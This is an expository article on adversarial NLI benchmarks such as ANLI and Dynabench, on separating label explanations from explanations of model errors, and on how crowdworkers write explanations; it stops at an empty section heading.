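# Written explanations in adversarial benchmarks, and whether robust models are also explainable

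## Adversarial benchmarks and the proposal to collect two explanations

An adversarial benchmark is a test for AI models that people build by trying to make a working model fail. Annotators write examples, the model answers each one immediately, and the examples it gets wrong go into the test. Dynabench is a web platform for building such tests. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *Dynabench*, where they also announced that annotators on one of its tasks would start writing two explanations for each example, one of why the answer is correct and one of why a model might get it wrong. They hoped this would lead to models at least as explainable as they are robust. The idea grew out of an earlier dataset, Adversarial NLI, which was a response to a weakness in the datasets before it.

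### Labels and shortcuts

A benchmark is a set of examples, each labeled with the answer that counts as correct. A model's score is usually the share of examples on which it gives that answer.

In natural language inference (NLI), each example pairs a context, or premise, with a statement called the hypothesis. The task is to say whether the context entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. In an example from Meta AI (2020), the context "Socrates is a man, and men are mortal" entails "Socrates is mortal" and contradicts "Socrates is immortal". It leaves open whether Socrates is a philosopher, so the label for that hypothesis is "neutral".

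Crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses in the large NLI datasets of the 2010s. Potts's lecture slides, *Natural Language Inference*, describe the Stanford corpus SNLI, which uses photo captions as premises and has some 550,000 training examples. Its successor, MNLI, took premises from more varied sources, such as fiction, government reports and telephone conversations.

People who write many statements fall into habits. An easy way to contradict a caption is to add "not", so words like "not", "no" and "never" in the hypothesis come to predict the label "contradiction", whatever the premise is. This is a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but doesn't justify it.

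Testing a model without the premise shows how much such patterns matter. A model given only the hypothesis can't judge whether it follows from the premise, so unless it uses these patterns, it should do no better than guessing, which gives about 33% with three labels. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) ran this test in *Adversarial NLI* with RoBERTa, a strong language model of the time. RoBERTa scored 71.8% on SNLI and 62.0% on MNLI with hypotheses alone, compared with 92.6% and about 91% with both texts. On SNLI, it achieved roughly two thirds of its improvement over guessing without the premise.

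Large models of 2026 still benefit from these patterns on the old datasets. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, deleted every noun from the test items, which makes many of them hard or impossible for a person to label. The models that answer without reasoning first kept between 36% and 72% of their above-chance accuracy on MNLI. They may still be able to draw the inference, since all eight large models in the study got at least 93% right on 148 new items without the best-known cues. An MNLI score cannot distinguish a model that used the cue from one that worked out the answer.

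### How Adversarial NLI works

If a model depends on a spurious correlation, a person can look for an example where the correlation points to the wrong label. In adversarial data collection, annotators do this systematically by writing examples against a live model, called the target model, and trying to make it err where another person would not. Researchers then train a new model on the examples the annotators found and repeat the process. The aim is adversarial robustness, the ability to answer correctly on inputs that someone has chosen or altered to cause errors.

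Nie and colleagues used this procedure to build Adversarial NLI (ANLI). A writer hired through the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk receives a context and a target label, and must write a hypothesis for which that label is right but the model gives a different answer. In one example, the context was a Wikipedia passage about Roberto Javier Mora García, a Mexican journalist, which mentions his assassination. The target label was entailment, which the interface showed as "definitely correct". The writer tried "Another individual laid waste to Roberto Javier Mora Garcia."

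The model answers immediately, and the writer sees the probability it assigns to each of the three labels. If the model picks the target label, the writer tries another hypothesis for the same context, up to 5 times in the first round and 10 times in later ones. In this case the model answered "neutral", so the attempt succeeded and the writer filled in an additional "reason" field.

Two other people then check the label. If both agree with the writer, the researchers keep the example. If only one does, a third verifier breaks the tie. Two verifiers who agree on a different label can overrule the writer, and the researchers discard examples without agreement. Writers earn a bonus for each success the verifiers confirm. Kiela and colleagues put the cost of creating and checking an ANLI example at close to $1.00, compared with about $0.50 for SNLI.

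Only confirmed model errors went into the development and test sets, and part of each test set came from writers whose work never appeared in training. The training sets also contain the failed attempts, which are the majority. Writers gave a reason only after a success, so most training examples have none.

| Round | Target model | Contexts | Training / development / test examples | Verified error rate | Mean number of tries |
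|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT-Large | Wikipedia | 16,946 / 1,000 / 1,000 | 18.33% | 3.4 |
| 2 | Group of RoBERTa models, with round 1 data in training | Wikipedia | 45,460 / 1,000 / 1,000 | 8.07% | 6.4 |
| 3 | Group of RoBERTa models, with round 2 data added | Wikipedia, news, fiction, speech, instructions | 100,459 / 1,200 / 1,200 | 8.60% | 6.4 |

The verified error rate is the share of all collected examples on which the target model was wrong and the verifiers confirmed the label. It fell by more than half after the first round. The rate rose slightly in round three, which added new kinds of text, but on Wikipedia contexts alone it fell again, to 6.92%. Nie and colleagues took the decline as a sign that the models were improving, assuming that the writers stayed equally good and the contexts equally hard.

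Nie and colleagues' training results also support this. RoBERTa trained only on SNLI and MNLI scored 47.6%, 25.4% and 22.1% on the three ANLI test sets. Adding all the ANLI rounds and a fact-checking dataset to the training data raised these scores to 73.8%, 48.9% and 44.4%. But a version given only the hypotheses from the same training data scored 46.3% on round two and 42.8% on round three, so the premise added less than three points on those rounds. Nie and colleagues concluded that the tests were too hard for the models of the day. The figures also mean that ANLI has some cues of its own, though weaker ones than SNLI. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found the same contrast in 2026. Without nouns, the systems that kept 36–72% of their above-chance accuracy on MNLI kept only 14–29% on ANLI.

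### Scores since 2020

Models have improved a good deal on ANLI since then. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, reported that the smaller models scored at chance and GPT-3 itself showed only "signs of life" on round three. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) tested base models as large as Llama 3.1 405B, with worked examples in the prompt, and none scored above 70% on that round.

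The November 2026 figures from Talman and Chatzikyriakidis are averages over the three rounds: 71.4% for GPT-4o, 75.2% for Qwen3.8-27B and 77.9% for Grok 4.7, against 56.1% for the RoBERTa model that Nie and colleagues released. Grok 4.7 reasons before it answers, and its figure comes from the first 400 items of each task. *The ROI of Small Examples* (Perez, Gabín and Parapar, 2026) reports macro-F1 scores, which weight the three labels equally, for six open models on round three alone. The best was 66.84, from the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 with 24 examples in its prompt.

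It is unclear how close the best current models are to solving ANLI. Neither 2026 study includes Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, and the OpenAI model in them dates from 2024. Developers' release papers are little help, since Madaan and colleagues found none for a large language model after GPT-3's that included an NLI benchmark. A score of 100% is also not a sensible target, because verifiers agreed with the writer's intended label only 84–86% of the time during collection.

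### One field for two questions

The idea of two explanations comes from the "reason" field. Nie and colleagues write that they asked why the writer believed the model had misclassified the example. Kiela and colleagues, several of whom had worked on ANLI, instead say that the annotator could use the field to "speculate about why" the model was fooled or to argue that the example was right. Explaining why the model was fooled gives an error explanation, which concerns the model, while explaining why the example is right gives a label explanation, which concerns the text and the world.

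The writer of the Mora García example explained both why the label was correct and why the model failed. The writer points out that Mora García was assassinated, so another person must have "laid waste" to him, and then guesses that the system had trouble because it did not recognize the phrase. Other writers explained only the label. One context described melee weapons as being for hand-to-hand combat, in contrast with ranged weapons, and the model wrongly accepted the hypothesis that they are good for both hand-to-hand and ranged combat. The reason reads, in full: "Melee weapons are good for hand to hand combat, but NOT ranged." This defends the label well but does not explain why the model went wrong.

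Nie and colleagues printed twelve examples with their reasons. All twelve reasons defend the label, and only three also offer a guess about the model. These hand-picked examples are a poor basis for generalizing about the whole dataset, but they show that one cannot simply treat the dataset's reasons as error explanations.

It is also unclear whether anyone checked the reasons. Meta AI's announcement can be read as saying that a second person did. The ANLI paper describes verifiers checking the label but doesn't mention them checking the reason.

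### The fourth round

Dynabench opened with four tasks: NLI, question answering, sentiment analysis and hate speech detection. The NLI task began with the three ANLI rounds, and Kiela and colleagues reported that collection of a fourth had begun. The fourth round would draw on a more diverse set of Wikipedia articles and use two target models with different architectures, so that the examples would not depend too closely on one model's weaknesses.

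The third change was that annotators would now give two explanations, "why an example is correct and why a target model might be wrong". The platform asked for the second explanation even when the model had answered correctly, in which case the annotator had to say why it could have been fooled. Dynabench also helped annotators with an "inspect model" view, which the ANLI paper does not mention. The view showed an attribution, a score for each part of the input that estimates that part's influence on the model's output.

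Kiela and colleagues hoped that separating the two kinds of information would provide "an additional layer of interpretability" and produce models at least as explainable as they are robust. They did not describe how to train models on the explanations or how to measure explainability.

No public release of the fourth-round explanations has turned up. *Dynatask* (2022), a paper on setting up new tasks on the platform, describes NLI as an ongoing project. Its summary of NLI work lists several follow-up projects but no finished fourth round. The platform has since moved to MLCommons, an engineering consortium known for its hardware benchmarks. MLCommons announced that the Dynabench community had contributed more than 500,000 examples, "all freely accessible to the public", which should include the fourth round.

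The usual sources have only the first three rounds. Hugging Face's dataset card for ANLI lists three rounds, and TensorFlow's *anli* page has files for the same three. A separate TensorFlow version lacks even the old reason field. The original code repository, Facebook Research's *Dynabench*, now only points to MLCommons and has no published releases, though a release there would be an unusual way to distribute a dataset. A copy may still exist in MLCommons' repository or on the Dynabench site.

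In the 2021 paper, Kiela and colleagues counted 170,294 NLI examples over four rounds. The three ANLI rounds total 169,265, so if both papers counted the same way, the fourth round had 1,029 examples when they wrote.

They also gave an error rate of 33.24% for the NLI task, which could well be the rate for the fourth round alone. It cannot cover all four rounds, because the rate for the first three was 9.52%, and another thousand examples could not have raised the total much above 10% even if the models had failed on every one. The fourth round had 1,029 examples, and 342 errors would give a rate of 33.24%, a match that would happen by chance about one time in ten. If the figure is for the fourth round alone, about two thirds of the error explanations in that early batch described errors that the verifiers had not confirmed, and many presumably described mistakes that the target models never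 made.

### What the proposal takes for granted

Without the data, one has to judge the proposal by its reasoning and by evidence from other datasets. A model is explainable to the extent that people can get a true and usable account of why it answers as it does. People can easily miss that an account is untrue, because plausibility (how convincing an explanation is to people) differs from faithfulness (how accurately it reflects what produced the answer).

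In one pair from SNLI, the premise describes a man inspecting a uniform, and the hypothesis is "The man is sleeping". Suppose a model answers "contradiction" and explains that nobody inspects a uniform in their sleep. Most people would find this explanation plausible, but it is unfaithful if the model gives the same answer to any hypothesis containing the word "sleeping", even without the premise.

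To get from two text boxes on a website to models that are at least as explainable as they are robust, quite a lot has to be true:

1. The two questions differ enough that separate answers are worth more than one mixed answer.
2. Annotators can answer both, including the one about a model whose workings they mostly cannot see.
3. There is some way to compare a model's explainability with its robustness, so that "at least as" has a meaning.
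4. What annotators write about a model's mistake is true of that model.
5. Training on explanations makes models more robust. Kiela and colleagues did not spell out how the explanations would affect a model, but training is the obvious route.
6. Robust models are easier to explain, or at any rate no harder.
7. When a robust model explains its own answers, the explanation is faithful as well as plausible.

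Some of these could fail without invalidating the rest. A wrong guess about why a model erred may still give an annotator a good idea for the next example, and label explanations could help in training even if every error explanation were useless. The third is harder to do without, because the hope was about a comparison.

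## Explaining a label and explaining a model's mistake

Label explanations and error explanations have to be checked differently, as the two-sentence reason for the Mora García example shows. The first sentence explains the label, and anyone who has the passage and knows the idiom "laid waste" can check it. The second is a guess that the phrase fooled the system. Rereading the passage doesn't help check this guess, because it is about a particular BERT model. It could be false even if the label is right and the first sentence explains it perfectly.

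In an explanation, someone explains something to someone. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) uses this description in a review of 65 datasets of explanations, and takes the "something" to be the label. The Mora García writer changed what was being explained from one sentence to the next, and arguably the audience too. A verifier who doubts the label needs the argument from the context, while a developer who wants to repair the model needs the guess about the idiom.

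Self-explanations, which a model writes about its own answer, are a further kind. It helps to ask the same three questions of each.

| | What is it about? | What would make it true? | Who could know? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label explanation | The text and the world | The facts in it hold, and they support the label | Anyone with the text and the background knowledge |
| Error explanation | One model's answer to one example | The cause it names did produce the wrong answer | Someone who can experiment on the model |
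| Self-explanation | The answer of the model that wrote it | The factors it names did produce the answer | Someone who can experiment on the model, and perhaps the model itself |

### Why this rather than that

People who ask why something happened usually have an alternative in mind. Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, gives the example of a program that classifies a picture as a crow. The beak, feathers and wings are a reasonable answer to "why a crow?" but don't help answer "why a crow rather than a magpie?", because magpies have them too. A good answer to the second question would mention the magpie's white coloring. Miller adopts the philosopher Lipton's rule that to explain why P happened rather than Q, we must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q.

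Every ANLI example that fooled a model comes with the correct label and the model's answer. If the correct label is "entailment" and the model answered "neutral", a label explanation has to show why "entailment" is right rather than "neutral", and an error explanation has to show why the model answered "neutral" instead. Neither explanation can replace the other, even though both compare the same two labels.

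The melee weapons reason only defends the label. It is a good reply to the model's answer, "entailment", but a weaker reply to the one verifier of three who chose "neutral". The context contrasts melee weapons with ranged ones, but whether that means melee weapons are bad at a distance is a matter of interpretation. People can settle this by arguing about the passage, without knowing that a model was involved.

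Label explanations have their own limits. Tan (2021), in *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations*, points out that people can predict something without being able to explain it. Most drivers know that the car will start when they turn the key, but few could say in detail why. In e-SNLI, a version of SNLI with written explanations, one annotator justified "Men are attending a festival" with "The men are attending the festival". Even good explanations leave out steps that the writer considers obvious. Tan also cites Nisbett and Wilson (1977), who found that people's reports of their own mental processes can be highly inaccurate. A label explanation is therefore best read as an argument for the label, because usually nobody checks whether it describes how the annotator arrived at that label.

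### Error explanations need an experiment

The guess about "laid waste" is an example of what the philosopher Peirce called abduction, which Miller's survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes. Abduction starts from a surprising fact. If the fact would be unsurprising were some hypothesis true, there is reason to suspect that the hypothesis is true. If the model did not recognize the idiom, we would expect it to answer "neutral". But we would expect the same answer if the error came from "another individual", a person the passage never mentions.

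To tell these apart, one can replace "laid waste to" with "killed" and run the model again. If the answer changes to "entailment", the writer's guess gains support. If it stays "neutral", the idiom was not the only problem. Why the model failed here but succeeded on a nearly identical input is what Miller calls a "why P but Q" question. One edit is rarely enough to answer it. *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (2023) notes that an edit can shift a model's focus to other parts of the input, so that the answer changes for a reason unrelated to the words replaced. Trying several replacements would help, as would putting "laid waste to" into sentences that the model otherwise labels correctly.

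An explanation can fit every error in a group and still be wrong about many of them. *Errudite* (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2019) studied a question-answering model called BiDAF. Four of the ten experts in its user study suspected that other names of the right type distracted the model, so that it would answer a "who" question with the wrong person. This explanation fitted 192 errors. However, the model was right 79% of the time when such distractors were present, and 80% of the time on all questions whose answer was a name, date or similar item. Wu and colleagues then replaced the wrong answer in each of the 192 passages with a meaningless symbol. The model switched to the correct answer in 48% of cases. In 29% it chose another wrong answer, almost always a different distractor, which still fits the explanation. In the remaining 23% it picked the same place in the text, which now held only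 the symbol, so those errors probably had another cause.

### Self-explanations and what readers take from them

A self-explanation can look exactly like a label explanation and still be unfaithful, as in the example of the man inspecting a uniform. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, since anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, for example when a judge relies on it to understand a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

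Highlights have a similar problem, even when the method guarantees that the classifier used only the highlighted words. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) discusses systems in which one component selects those words and another classifies the text from them. Readers may take the highlight for a summary made before the decision, or for evidence picked out afterwards. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a review that calls a film about the history of Iran interesting but its short length disappointing. The selecting component associates "Iran" with negative reviews and predicts "negative", but it passes on only the word "disappointed" because it was trained to imitate human highlights. The classifier receives only that word, yet the highlight would still mislead a reader about why the system answered "negative", since changing "Iran" to "Hawaii"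 would reverse the answer.

Researchers say a model has privileged access if it can describe its own reasons more accurately than an outside observer can. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained several models to describe internal features of Llama-3.1-8B. Llama-3.1-8B itself scored 76 out of 100, while the much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored at most 74. But the older Llama-3-8B scored 77, so the advantage may come more from being similar to the model described than from being the same model. Without the training, a method that had Llama-3.1-8B describe its own features scored only 40.

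Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, reexamined experiments in which models had seemed to report their internal states. Simple classifiers that saw only the input did as well as the models, so those results can be achieved without knowledge of a model's internal states. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the overall evidence "mixed". *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model can correctly describe itself as a transformer because it was trained to, without inspecting itself. For now, a model's explanation of its own behavior needs the same outside check as an annotator's guess about that behavior.

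### Cases that test the distinction

When two models fail on the same example, one explanation of the label can serve both, but each model needs its own explanation of its error. One might fail because of the idiom and the other because of the phrase "another individual". Dynabench's fourth round used two architectures as targets, so an annotator who writes "the model" may be describing either. Nie and colleagues found signs that BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa have different weaknesses. Models with the same architecture shared more errors. In rounds two and three, a RoBERTa model chosen at random from the targets answered each attempt, yet the target models scored only about 20% on the resulting test sets, well below chance. Even so, models that share an error may not share its cause.

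**A model can be right for a bad reason.** The model in the SNLI example answers "contradiction" whenever it sees "sleeping". When that answer is correct, the label explanation is true but irrelevant to what the model did, and there is no mistake for an error explanation to describe. Changing the premise to a man asleep in bed would expose the problem, because the model would still answer "contradiction". The question "Why might a model be wrong?" could prompt an annotator to think of this test, but "What is the model relying on?" would be more direct.

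ANLI writers saw only the model's probabilities, but they saw them after every attempt, so they could run small experiments. A writer who had tried "killed" before "laid waste to" would have had some evidence about whether the idiom caused the model's mistake. However, the job ended as soon as the model failed, which is when testing the reason for the failure would have been useful. In the later rounds, a different model could also answer each attempt, which makes comparisons between attempts less reliable.

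Dynabench's "inspect model" view also shows annotators an attribution score for each word. A high score for "waste" would suggest where to look, but not whether the model failed to recognize the idiom or took it literally. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) tested whether such scores help people manipulate a model. Participants edited hotel reviews to make a detector of fake reviews less confident, and some had seen highlighted words during practice. With a BERT model, two standard attribution methods did not help. One was integrated gradients, a variant of which Dynabench uses. A set of general cue words from a simpler model trained to imitate BERT did help. People are only slightly better than chance at spotting fake reviews, so participants had few expectations of their own to project onto the detector. NLI annotators have many, and could easily mistake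 their own reasons for the model's.

Dynabench asked for an explanation of the model's error even when the model had not made one. The question "why was the model fooled?" has no true answer in these cases, because it presupposes that the model was fooled. The annotator can instead predict that this kind of wording will fool this model, or another one, on some other occasion. That prediction may be useful, and one can test it by writing more such examples, but it should be kept separate from explanations of actual errors.

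### From two answers to an interpretable model

Kiela and colleagues did not explain why separate answers would add interpretability. The argument must assume that the two answers carry different information, and the ANLI examples support this assumption.

Mixing the answers loses some of that information. Prasad, Nie and colleagues (2020) ran into this problem in *To what extent do human explanations of model behavior align* when they compared ANLI reasons with attributions. A word's attribution is positive if the word pushed the model toward the correct label and negative if it pushed the model away. Words from label explanations should tend to have positive scores, and words from error explanations negative ones. Since the reasons mix both kinds, Prasad and colleagues discarded the signs and used only the sizes. Separate fields would have let them keep the signs. One could split the Mora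 García reason by hand, but the melee weapons reason contains no error explanation to extract.

The argument also depends on error explanations being specific enough to test, and on someone testing them. Adding a second text box doesn't guarantee either. "It did not recognize the phrase" is specific enough, but even experts can interpret vaguer descriptions differently. When Wu and colleagues asked researchers to reproduce one error category from a published analysis, the researchers' groups ranged from 13.8% to 45.2% of all errors.

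The weakest premise is that knowledge about the target model will make later models more explainable. If training on the collected examples works, the new model no longer makes the mistake, and even a correct explanation of the error describes a model that has been replaced. The explanation may still help if the new model has the same weakness, but someone has to check that again. The explanation of the label remains valid because the text has not changed.

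This durability leads to the main objection, which is that a label explanation contains no information about any model. It would be the same if no model had ever read the example, so it is hard to see how collecting it could make a model more interpretable. In line with this objection, Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using human-provided labels in tests of faithfulness, because people's ideas of what a model should do would push the results toward plausibility.

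One needs a standard to recognize a bad reason. Jacovi and Goldberg describe how a developer might use highlights to debug a model, by checking whether it used the wrong part of the input or drew the wrong conclusion from the right part. These two errors have different remedies. In the Mora García example, the developer can learn from the label explanation that the right parts are the assassination and the phrase "laid waste".

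This seems partly right. The developer must first find out what the model relied on, which the label explanation cannot help with. Comparing the label explanation with the model's self-explanation would only show how two arguments for the same label differ. A difference is not always a fault. Wiegreffe and Marasović warn that scoring against a dataset with one explanation per example can unfairly penalize a model for giving another good one.

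## Collecting explanations from annotators

The Dynabench proposal assumes that annotators can write both kinds of explanation well. Few projects have asked for error explanations, so most of the evidence concerns label explanations. The best-known collection, e-SNLI (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018), has about 569,000 examples. It adds explanations written by 6,325 Mechanical Turk workers to SNLI.

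### Highlight first, then write

A worker saw the premise, the hypothesis and the correct label. In one pair the premise is "An adult dressed in black holds a stick", the hypothesis is "An adult is walking away, empty-handed", and the label is contradiction. The worker highlighted the words that seemed essential and then wrote: "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed."

The web form required each explanation to have at least three words and not copy the premise or the hypothesis. It also had to contain at least half of the highlighted words, plus some others, because a good explanation connects the key words instead of listing them. For a contradiction, workers had to highlight words in both texts. For a neutral pair, they could highlight words only in the hypothesis, and Wiegreffe and Marasović say these highlights cannot justify the label. A pair is neutral because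 of something missing from the premise, which workers cannot highlight.

Camburu and colleagues also wanted explanations that make sense on their own. They preferred "Anyone can knit, not just women" to "It cannot be inferred they are women". Wiegreffe and Marasović warn against treating such a rule as a general standard, because an explanation that refers to the text can be just as valid.

Camburu and colleagues graded 1,000 explanations by hand, with partial credit for incomplete ones, and found an error rate of 9.62% overall and 19.55% for entailment. An entailment explanation has to cover every part of the hypothesis that the premise doesn't state, while one good reason is enough for the other two labels. Workers had an incentive to be brief and often gave only one reason. In many entailment pairs, the hypothesis also nearly repeats the premise, which leaves little to explain.

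### Are templates a fault?

Annotators can quickly explain a label by pasting both texts into a stock sentence, such as "Just because [premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis]". Camburu and colleagues listed 56 such templates, flagged every explanation within ten edits of one, and collected new explanations for the flagged examples, which made up 11% of the total. The filter missed some, and *NILE* (2020), a later system trained on e-SNLI, dropped the remaining explanations that contained the whole premise or hypothesis, leaving about 532,000 training examples.

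Even after this cleaning, the explanations were formulaic. Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues identified common templates for each label, 28 in all, in *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations* (2019). Workers often wrote "X implies Y" for entailment, "Just because X, doesn't mean Y" for neutral and "One cannot X and Y simultaneously" for contradiction. Camburu and colleagues call this "a natural consequence of the task". Wiegreffe and Marasović largely agree. They recommend that researchers first study how people explain a task and, if the explanations have a natural structure, build that structure into the form.

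"X implies Y" is on both lists, so using that template doesn't make an explanation bad. In the rejected version, X is the entire premise and Y the entire hypothesis, and a short program could write that for every entailment pair in the dataset. In the explanation about the stick, X is "holds a stick" and Y is "using hands", which neither text mentions, so the worker had to supply the step that makes the two texts incompatible.

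An experiment in the e-SNLI paper supports this distinction. A model given only the hypothesis got 66 of 100 labels right, but a similar model produced only about 7 correct explanations for the same examples. When a comparable model was given both the premise and the hypothesis, about half of its explanations were correct. A model can often guess the label without the premise, but it needs information from the premise to fill in the template properly.

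However, the formulas can give away the label. A classifier given only the explanation predicted the label correctly 96.83% of the time. This is partly desirable, since a good explanation makes clear which answer it supports. But "just because" points to "neutral" before the reader has learned anything about the pair, much as "not" in a hypothesis points to "contradiction".

### What happens with fewer checks

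Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, used a similar but looser procedure to collect CoS-E, a set of explanations for multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. Workers saw the question and the correct answer, highlighted words in the question and wrote an explanation of at least four words. The procedure had no rules for particular kinds of answer, and only one worker explained each question.

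Version 1.11 of CoS-E has 10,962 examples. Wiegreffe and Marasović found that 529 of them, almost 5%, have the explanation "rivers flow trough [sic] valleys", which they suspect a single worker pasted in. The statement is true but does not explain the answers it accompanies. Another 522 explanations are variants of "this word is the most relevant", and 134 read "health complications", which in one case is the reason given for filling a printer with ink. These three groups account for about 11% of the dataset.

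The sentence about rivers has four words, the minimum the form accepted. "Health complications" has two, so the length check evidently did not work on every example. Rajani and colleagues acknowledged that many explanations were still noisy after their checks but judged them good enough to train a language model.

Rajani and colleagues also noticed that many explanations mention the wrong answers, because workers had justified the right one by eliminating the others. They took this to mean that people find the questions hard to reason about. But elimination may also suit the task, since workers had to explain why one answer was right rather than the others, and ruling out the others does this directly.

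### Does justifying an example make it harder?

Asking annotators for explanations might also improve their examples, because a writer who has to justify an example may think harder about it. Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues (2021) tested this in *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol* by randomly assigning Mechanical Turk workers to one of four procedures for writing multiple-choice questions about short passages. Each procedure produced around 1,500 questions.

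The justification group also wrote one to three sentences per question explaining how to reach the answer and what made the question challenging. Two other groups went through a tutorial and three rounds of practice with feedback, and only the better writers advanced. Experts graded the work in one of these groups, and crowdworkers did most of the grading in the other.

A low model score can mean that a question is hard or that it is badly written. To tell which, Nangia and colleagues had ten people answer about 500 questions from each group. They used four of the ten answers, plus the writer's own, to settle the correct answer, and the other six to estimate human accuracy. They then compared people with models on the questions where agreement on the correct answer was unanimous.

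| Procedure | Cost per question | RoBERTa's accuracy, all questions | Human lead over RoBERTa, unanimous questions | Human lead over UnifiedQA, unanimous questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing only | $1.75 | 88.8% | 7.0 points | 2.9 points |
| Writing and justification | $2.00 | 86.5% | 5.5 points | 2.9 points |
| Feedback from crowdworkers | $5.00 | 81.8% | 9.7 points | 1.4 points |
| Feedback from experts | $3.76 | 81.3% | 13.9 points | 6.7 points |

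Collecting written justifications did not make the questions harder. With justifications, RoBERTa's accuracy was about two points lower on the full set, but the gap between human and model accuracy was slightly smaller on the unanimous questions. Expert feedback roughly doubled that gap for both models.

The justification group did better on one measure. Given the passage and answer options but not the question, RoBERTa picked the right option for 57.9% of this group's questions, compared with 69.9% for the group that only wrote questions. The justification group's answers may therefore have been harder to guess from superficial cues, although the 69.9% figure varied a good deal between runs.

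Nangia and colleagues read a random sample of 100 justifications and found that about 48% were duplicates or near-duplicates, nearly all of them trivial, such as "Good and deep knowledge is needed to answer this question". The rest were generally much better, with specific reasons and comments on the wrong options. Workers had no explicit incentive to write good justifications, and nobody removed those who wrote filler, so the trial does not show whether justification would help with stricter screening. ANLI's bonuses did not reward good reasons either.

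### One label, several reasons

Careful annotators can also give different explanations for the same label. e-SNLI hides much of this variation, because each training example has one explanation and workers had to justify a label that someone else had chosen. For *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI*, Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023) let annotators choose their own labels and explain them. Their dataset, LiveNLI, has 1,415 explanations for 122 MNLI items, with at least ten per item.

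In one item, the speaker in the premise is sick of winter because everything looks dead, and the hypothesis is "I'm so sick of summer". One annotator chose contradiction because the speaker is talking about winter, not summer. Another chose the same label because someone who hates dead foliage probably loves summer. A third chose neutral because a person can complain about both seasons. The two who chose contradiction made different assumptions, so someone could reject one argument and still accept the other.

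Jiang and colleagues found such differences within a label in 16 items, about 13%. The share was much higher in *LiTEx* (2025), where an annotator sorted three explanations for each of 1,002 e-SNLI items into eight types of reasoning, such as word meaning, missing information and world knowledge. In 61.2% of items, the explanations were of more than one type. This share was 78% for entailment and 48% for neutral.

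The two figures measure different things. Jiang and colleagues counted explanations that focused on different parts of the text or made different assumptions, whereas *LiTEx* counts types of reasoning. In one of its examples, the statement that a person in a straw hat is standing outside with a pile of coconuts entails that a person is near the pile. Two annotators gave practically the same reason, that someone with a pile of coconuts is near it, yet one explanation was classified as word meaning and the other as general knowledge. The 61% therefore overstates how often people's reasons differ.

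VariErr lets researchers compare the same annotators across many items. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), four annotators labeled 500 MNLI items and wrote a sentence for every label they chose, which gave 1,933 explanations. In *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the eight explanation types from *LiTEx* to VariErr and LiveNLI. Where all four annotators chose the same label, two of their explanations had the same type 76% of the time in VariErr, and 62% of the time among four LiveNLI annotators.

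The annotators also had personal styles. One LiveNLI annotator appealed to general knowledge in 54% of explanations, while two others did so in 20% or less. When each example has only one annotator, as in most of e-SNLI, the kinds of reasons in the dataset depend partly on who annotated each example. *Fine-Grained Perspectives* (2026) treats these differences as information and trains models on VariErr to write explanations in a particular annotator's style.

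This makes it risky to score a model's explanation by its similarity to a single reference. A model that argued from the speaker's love of summer would lose points if the reference mentioned only the winter. Using several references doesn't solve the problem if the score only counts shared wording. In e-SNLI's test set, people's third explanations scored 22.51 against the first two on BLEU, a standard measure of word overlap. A model scored 22.40, although only about 35% of its explanations for examples it labeled correctly were right. Camburu and colleagues concluded that BLEU was unreliable here and graded by hand. According to *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* (2023), papers that evaluate on e-SNLI typically compare only 50 to 100 explanations by hand.

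### Remedies and their price

Annotators who explain a label that someone else chose may not believe it, and Wiegreffe and Marasović describe the resulting explanation as a hypothesis at best and a guess at worst. One remedy, used in LiveNLI and VariErr, is to have the same person choose the label and explain it. Where this isn't practical, Wiegreffe and Marasović suggest at least asking annotators whether they agree with the label. ANLI mostly avoids the problem because its writers, though given a target label, wrote the hypothesis to fit it.

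Annotators can also judge explanations, as VariErr's annotators did with their own and one another's. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) notes that they judged the pooled explanations two months later without seeing who had written them. If an annotator rejects their own earlier explanation, the original label was more likely a mistake than a real difference of opinion.

Wiegreffe and Marasović would go further and have the second person edit the explanation, an approach they call "collect-and-edit". As indirect evidence, they cite an experiment in which people who edited NLI hypotheses left fewer spurious cues in part of the data than people who wrote them from scratch. Another advantage of editing is that the original version can serve as a negative explanation, an example of a bad reason for a correct label. Explanations that receive low ratings from judges can serve the same purpose.

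The remaining remedy is to collect several explanations per item, especially for test sets. Three explanations can show that more than one reason is possible, but ten or more, as in LiveNLI, give a much better idea of the range of reasons.

Higher-quality data costs more to collect. ANLI's examples cost about $1.00 each, twice as much as SNLI's, and Kiela and colleagues put MNLI's at $0.64. In the trial by Nangia and colleagues, asking for a justification added $0.25 to the cost of a question. At that rate, one explanation for each of ANLI's 169,265 examples would cost about $42,000, and Nangia's sample suggests that nearly half of those explanations could be filler. Checking explanations adds more work. VariErr's four annotators, for example, made 7,732 judgments on their 1,933 explanations, or four per explanation.

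### Experts and models as writers

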